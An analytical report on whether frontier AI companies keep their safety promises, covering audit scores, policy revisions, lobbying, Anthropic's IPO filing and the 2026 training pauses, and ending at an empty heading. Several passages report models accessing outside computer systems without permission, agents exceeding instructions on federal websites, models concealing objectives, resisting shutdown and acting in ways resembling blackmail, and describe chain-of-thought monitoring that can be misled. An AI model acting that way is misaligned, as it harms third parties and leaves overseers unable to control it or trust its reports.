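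OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon each scored 67%. The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, scored zero, and none earned all three points. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The second figure can't be right, because the other five companies could have earned at most two points each, or 10 of the 48 possible points (21%).

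These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero, though it may have good security reasons for not disclosing this. The signatories had not promised to publish anything except under the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could reveal more without weakening security, since at least one company met each of the security indicators.

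The scoring could also be generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which OpenAI missed.

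By the end of 2024, the frontier companies could document that they had kept most of a fairly modest set of promises, which is better than critics of the industry might expect. But no company had promised the White House that it would do enough to keep control of systems much more capable than today's, so no indicator measured whether any company was doing so.

### Grades for existential safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) addresses this question. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For the July 2026 edition of the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*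 (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the questionnaire. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
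| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. The experts acknowledged some constructive attempts, such as Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also questioned whether developers can keep AI safe by inspecting a model's internal workings or its written reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

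These grades reflect seven people's views of what a responsible company should do. The panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both warned about existential risk for years. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. A panel that thought superintelligence was far off might have given higher grades. But the panel's overall pessimism should affect the ranking of the companies less than it affects their grades, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also scored highly in the White House audit.

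In the two assessments, OpenAI earned 83% for documenting what it had promised the White House and a D+ for existential safety. Much of the gap comes from the harder standard used for the second grade, rather than from anything OpenAI did between the assessments.

The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. Anthropic's change is the easiest to trace because the company published the successive versions of its policy and explained the change at length.

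### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. If a model became capable enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter protections against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic scaled faster than it could comply with the safety procedures.

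Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic also turned some required safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard of security against the theft of model weights. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

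Anthropic's commitment to pause originally depended only on its own safeguards, but what remains of it depends on competitors. According to TIME, Anthropic promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix of the same name.

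Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger level. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness. Third, perhaps no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the strictest standard "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

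Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Instead, it now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside experts reviewing the reports in some circumstances. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement to Business Insider that also cited "heightened competition", along with a lack of effective regulation.

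People who follow Anthropic disagree about whether it broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the policy always allowed revision and warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. In a comment on the post, one reader recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy did bind the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think the revision broke a commitment.

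Anthropic said that it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so by its own account it never refused a pause that the policy required. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when competition had given it more to lose. Anyone who relied on what the employees said has a reasonable complaint, even if the written policy allowed the change.

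The revision is consistent with the idea that companies feel unable to act alone, and Anthropic gives this explanation itself. It also counts against the argument that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more careful. That argument has some support, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. But by June 2026 all three companies had weakened the most burdensome part of their frameworks. The safeguards that survived were ones Anthropic said it had been able to introduce "at reasonable costs".

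### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a more precise promise in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. It set up a "superalignment" team to do this, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

The 20% pledge applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's computing power. OpenAI has expanded enormously since then, which makes the pledge much smaller than it sounded. If the company used ten times as much computing power over the pledge's four years as it had secured at the start, it could keep the promise by devoting 2% of the total to alignment.

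OpenAI does not appear to have given the team even that much computing power. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that the team had never received close to the promised amount. They also said OpenAI had never explained whether the 20% would come in equal yearly portions or some other way. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than a year into its planned four years, and moved its work to other groups.

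The four years do not end until July 2027, and OpenAI could say that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts towards the total, but it has published no accounts that would let anyone check. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike, who led the team, publicly complained of the same shortage. Of the promises whose outcome outsiders can judge, this is the clearest case of a frontier company doing less about existential risk than it said it would. OpenAI's leaders had understood the problem well enough to announce a team, a budget and a deadline for solving it.

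### How much companies spend on safety

Current figures on AI companies' safety work are scarce. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic said about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. The company did not disclose its safety spending in the draft share-offering document that Reuters reviewed.

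The 6% covers computing for research, not the computing that runs Claude for customers, so safety research takes a smaller share of Anthropic's total computing. The figure is for one week, which may have been unusual, for example if a large training run was under way. It also depends on what the company counts as safety, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be called alignment or product improvement. Some safety research needs many skilled people but little computing, so 6% could understate the effort.

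Figures for staff and research output have similar gaps. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. His count was an outside estimate and does not cover the two years since. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) put the share of AI publications that concern safety at 1% to 3%, a figure that excludes companies' unpublished work.

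Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Even Anthropic, the highest-scoring company in the Safety Index, falls far short of that if its sample week was typical, though budgets and computing are different measures. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities, and no calculation shows that it would be enough or that 6% is too little. But a company that told the public there was a serious chance of extinction would have some difficulty explaining why over 90% of its research computing went to other things. Anthropic would presumably answer that safety research is only useful if the company stays at the frontier, which takes most of the computing.

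### What Altman told the Senate in 2023 and 2025

It is harder to test whether leaders play down the risks than whether they kept a promise, because the first requires knowing what they believe. One approach is to look for changes in what they say about the risks when the danger does not seem to have changed.

In the best-known example, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away from companies that broke safety standards. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology.

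The two positions are hard to reconcile. In his written testimony in 2023, Altman had suggested licensing and testing requirements for both the development and the release of the most capable models, so it is difficult to argue that he meant only licensing developers and not approving each of their products. He had also changed his emphasis from what AI might do to people to what regulation might do to the industry.

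But Altman could oppose a licensing agency without denying that AI is dangerous. He might have come to think the agency would be slow or incompetent, or he might have been adapting to a new administration that disliked regulation. His statements about the danger changed less. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he published a month after the 2025 testimony, is much more optimistic, but in it he still put solving alignment first among the things that need to happen. Reading only the essay would leave someone less worried than reading only the 2015 post. That counts as downplaying if Altman was privately as worried as before, and nobody outside his circle knows whether he was.

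Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). By contrast, the Future of Life Institute concluded that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI offer reassuring messages that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Hinton had singled out Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as somebody who wants to do something about the risks. Hassabis may well want to, but the institute advised the company to bring its policy positions into line with its leaders' stated commitments on safety.

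### Lobbying

Lobbying can reveal more than speeches, because companies lobby over the exact wording of rules that would bind them. In an early example, OpenAI argued in a 2022 paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a category that would have brought strict duties under the AI Act. TIME published the paper in 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. OpenAI had asked in private for lighter rules than its public statements suggested. This doesn't contradict Altman's fears about superintelligence, because few people considered GPT-3 dangerous.

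California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was a better test. It would have required every developer of the largest models doing business in the state to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut its models down. A company that wanted to be careful but feared losing to less careful rivals had reason to support such a rule, or at least help fix its drafting. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate such risks. Its call for federal regulation would be more convincing if it had pressed for equally demanding federal rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

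Anthropic took a middle position. It first asked the legislature to remove the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers amended the bill, it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. A year later it endorsed SB 53, the weaker law that California did adopt. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion, a critic describes the company's opposition to enforcement before harm as part of a pattern of resisting oversight while keeping up an image of supporting it, and says Anthropic also opposed independent agencies and whistleblower protections. Preferring penalties after the fact is reasonable for most risks but makes little sense for extinction, because nobody would be left to impose them. The critic has therefore found a real tension between Anthropic's opposition to enforcement before harm and what it says about the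 stakes.

People and companies in the AI industry have also given political money to both sides of the debate over regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim wrote when it launched that it aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI. By October 2026 the fund was struggling and reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force. Anthropic had given $20 million to a pro-safety group in February. Brockman's donation was personal, and many OpenAI staff would disagree with it. But OpenAI's chief scientist has warned that no lab can safely keep going at full speed for much longer, so outsiders can fairly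 ask whether the president or the chief scientist speaks for the company.

This record is stronger evidence of concealment than anything in the companies' speeches, but it isn't conclusive, because a person can sincerely fear superintelligence and still think a particular bill is bad. A long run of opposition to every binding rule, including rules that met a company's earlier objections, would count heavily against that company. OpenAI's record comes closer to that than Anthropic's.

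### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the registration statement for its initial public offering. Such documents deserve attention because US law lets investors sue over material misstatements or omissions without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company that must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

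The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's equivalent document. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

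Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the prospectus's key sentence in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This sentence would be true even if only two employees had once mentioned the subject, and an investor couldn't tell from it who holds the concerns, how likely they think the outcome is or when it might happen.

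Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and "only in the passive voice", and that it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business. A few weeks before the filing, Evan Hubinger had been far blunter in a post that put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. *The State of AI*, a commentary site, pointed out before the filing appeared that Hubinger, a serving head of alignment research, would be on record contradicting Anthropic if it underplayed the danger.

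He has a fair case. An investor who read only the filing would come away with a milder view of the danger than Amodei and Hubinger have expressed. But it is odd to call this concealment when the chief executive's own estimate is public. The filing also counts against the suspicion that the company talks about doom to impress investors, since the company used its mildest wording in the document written for them.

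Anthropic was more specific about its existing models. Nolan quotes its warning that its models increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could therefore undermine that work. The company also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In the draft Reuters saw, it wrote that a model's awareness of being tested places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It reported that in tests its models had tried to resist shutdown and behaved in ways "resembling blackmail".

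These admissions are better evidence than the number of risks listed. Investors rarely sue a company for warning them too much, so lawyers have good reason to include remote possibilities, and listing a risk doesn't show that managers worry about it. But statements about what existing models have done are either true or false, and the company has little to gain by inventing them. They show that Anthropic's leaders know their methods for checking AI systems are getting less reliable as the systems improve.

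The filing also bears on whether Anthropic acts on what it knows. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core plan is to have AI develop better AI, it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and it won't slow down on its own. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Amodei rang the opening bell at Nasdaq on 19 November, the day the shares began trading, and said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, which sounds like a promise that doesn't depend on what anyone else does. If Mowshowitz is right about the filing, Anthropic told investors something different from what Amodei told the public.

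Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting of it to investors in private. The contradiction may be real, but the plan is hardly private, since it appears in a public filing.

### What strong proof would look like

Researchers have strong proof that a company in another industry, ExxonMobil, knew more than it admitted. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that the oil company's own scientists made between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and scientific papers, with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method. On average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, and they were as good as independent scientists' forecasts. Meanwhile,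 the company publicly dismissed climate models as too uncertain to act on. The evidence is strong because the forecasts have dates and numbers, came from people whose job was to make them, and contradict what the company told the public on the same question. Comparable evidence about an AI company might be a memo in which its researchers put the chance of losing control of AI by 2035 at 20%, written in the same month that its chief executive told Congress the chance was negligible.

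The richest set of internal AI company documents so far comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, over its change from a non-profit into a commercial company. None of the well-known ones is like that memo. In a May 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He clearly thought the technology was dangerous, but he had written on his blog three months earlier that it was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, so his private and public statements on this matched. The email is better evidence that OpenAI's founders believed from the start that taking part would lower the risk.

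Other documents do show people saying one thing and thinking another, but about openness and corporate structure. In January 2016 Sutskever told his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. In his private notes from 2017, Brockman worried that if they told Musk they were committed to the non-profit and changed its form three months later, "it was a lie". These passages damage OpenAI's reputation for candour, but neither man was hiding an estimate of how likely AI was to kill people.

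The evidence most directly about safety was the testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said under oath that Altman, the chief executive, had falsely told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before its internal safety board. If she is right, he misled a senior colleague about a safety procedure, which is serious by the company's own rules. But her testimony does not show whether he thought the model was dangerous, and he may have wanted to skip the review because he thought it was not.

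The Musk case produced no Exxon-style memo, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. Musk's lawyers were trying to prove that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so they had little reason to look for internal forecasts of catastrophe, and the case did not open the files of Google DeepMind or Meta. AI companies may also have made fewer such forecasts than Exxon, whose scientists could calculate how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet. There is no accepted method for calculating the chance that people lose control of AI.

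## Pauses, withheld models and the 2026 calls for a slowdown

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work on some models and held back others that they could have sold. These steps were visible to outsiders and are the main evidence against the charge that insiders fail to act. Most of them came after models at both companies had accessed outside computer systems without permission during tests in mid-2026.

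| Date (2026) | Step | How long it lasted | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals Claude Mythos but restricts its release | Unclear | Lost sales, amount unknown |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a global pause mechanism | Not applicable | Almost nothing |
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some evaluations and training to improve security | Some work resumed quickly, some was still on hold in mid-August | Delayed research and reassigned engineers |
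| August | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Delays, plus extra computing for monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | An abandoned training run |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor came out in November | A planned October release |

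### What each step cost

Axios reports that Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Withholding such a model from most customers means giving up sales. Amodei wrote in November, without giving a figure, that Anthropic had "at many points" sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. But announcing the model also advertised Anthropic's abilities. The decision to withhold it is good evidence that Anthropic will restrict a product that could help hackers today, but weaker evidence about how the company treats existential risk.

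The June call for a pause mechanism was about existential risk, but it bound nobody, so making it required little sacrifice. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

The July incidents disrupted the companies' work more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked the remaining work case by case. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. It then paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, according to a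 Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models OpenAI meant to release. When OpenAI announced it on 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold until there was more evidence of alignment. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum.

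OpenAI says that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a 20% increase in overhead during development, which is too broad, because development also includes computing that OpenAI does not monitor in this way. Under the new rules, staff should pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Part of the monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write down as they work, but research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals (Fortune, 2026).

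OpenAI announced its next pause on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI later said the pause had begun on 20 September, the day of a separate incident in a test environment, so the public learned of it five days into the 11-day pause. OpenAI lost those 11 days and, because it chose not to restart the affected run, the work that had gone into that run. Customers were unaffected because ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running.

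OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a company giving up a model it could have sold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, out by mid-November, so the decision delayed its next flagship by several weeks at most.

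### Why OpenAI might have paused

A company whose agents have broken into another firm's systems has ordinary reasons to stop and check what went wrong. It could face lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. An executive who didn't believe AI could cause human extinction would probably have paused too. The pauses are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI acts on incidents that have already happened, but only modest evidence that it acts on a fear of losing control of future systems.

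OpenAI did more than make repairs. It kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. It also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Delaying a potentially record-breaking share sale may be a bigger sacrifice than any of the pauses, although companies delay share sales for many reasons.

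OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier because of heavy use of GPT-6 Astra. A company that is short of computing power loses less by pausing training if it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. This doesn't show that the safety reasons were false, but it means OpenAI gave up a little less by pausing than it appears.

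The pauses were weaker than outside regulation because OpenAI itself decided when to stop, which safeguards were adequate and when to start again. It had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but nobody outside the company had to agree. In an account published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds. These are real changes, if they work as described.

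### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Siddiqui reports, citing Bloomberg, that by early September Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly doing the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's July incident had also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

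He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, including to the way it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

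For the international step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with a deterrent.

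*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators access too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Both Musk and Amodei have commercial interests in the matter. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, and a slowdown might suit the company that is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that company was Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares. But giving outsiders access is an odd way to protect a lead, since it mainly exposes the company that offers it.

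Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". People who think only a full stop would be responsible will judge that he is doing too little, but they can't accuse him of breaking a promise to stop.

Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Now, he wrote, "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. By that reasoning, a pause of a few weeks is far shorter than the delay he thinks would help.

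Anthropic executives also asked for binding rules. Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Altman said he would welcome a "federal framework" of safety standards, a shift from his warning in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before dealing with safety.

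The US government offered something milder. President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", though he had just agreed with Chinese leader Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei described it more favourably, saying that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his plan for evaluators.

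### Proposals for agreed limits

To hold AI below a limit, companies need a way to measure how capable it is. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. At each point in a passage, the model gives some probability *p* to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The model's *loss* is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8.

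Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. To begin, he published OpenAI's own results, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November. He acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

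On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea of limits in a post called *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and to prove that their safeguards work before going further. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

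In calling for shared limits on superintelligence, Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They put this in writing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they play down existential risk. It also seems at odds with Brockman's donation to a fund that opposes AI regulation. Someone can consistently prefer a voluntary agreement among companies to a law, but such an agreement depends on every company keeping its word.

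Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He said he was eager to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He agreed that AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he doubted that a limit could be based on loss alone. Loss measures a model after pretraining and takes no account of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and the limit would give it a reason to do so. Kaplan also thought companies could game the measure fairly easily.

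These are serious objections, and he raised them while offering to help. The exchange also somewhat supports Amodei's idea that companies can push one another to be more careful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had thanked Pachocki for publishing the figures, adding that this was "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic published its own figures 12 days after OpenAI did. But sharing a chart is much easier than holding back a model, and by 5 December the companies had not agreed on a limit.

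### Whether progress slowed

The simplest test of a slowdown is whether AI improved more slowly after September. One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released by 11 September, held the record with 169. Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon after.

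The public frontier did not slow down in the two months after the chief executives called for a slowdown. The record rose by 5 points in that time, roughly twice as fast as the trend of 14 points a year, which would have added about 2.3 points.

Yet this can't show whether they meant it. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 58 days after Amodei's essay, and companies start work on a frontier model long before they release it. OpenAI began training a stronger model on 28 August, ten days after it announced its August pause and about two weeks before Altman endorsed the slowdown. The record also rises in jumps, so the gap between two records is a poor measure of the underlying rate.

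The pauses were also too short to show up in the index. OpenAI's August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if all AI progress had stopped for those 25 days, the record would have been only about one point lower, based on the trend. A single release can easily hide a difference of that size.

Data on unreleased models would make a better test, because a company can withhold models from the public while building stronger ones. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts. Anthropic was therefore still making substantial progress in private two months after Amodei's essay, though it may have started on that model before he wrote it.

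In the same report, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. An agreement that capped only the computing power used in a training run could miss models like these.

The evaluator METR reported on 20 November that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase in a year. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is strong evidence that AI is still improving very quickly, but a trend fitted to a series of models can't isolate the effect of promises made ten weeks earlier.

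Amodei had predicted that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. He may well be right, but that makes the plan hard to test from outside. If AI keeps improving quickly, he can reply that it would otherwise have improved even faster. Outsiders therefore need to check whether the companies took the specific steps they promised.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

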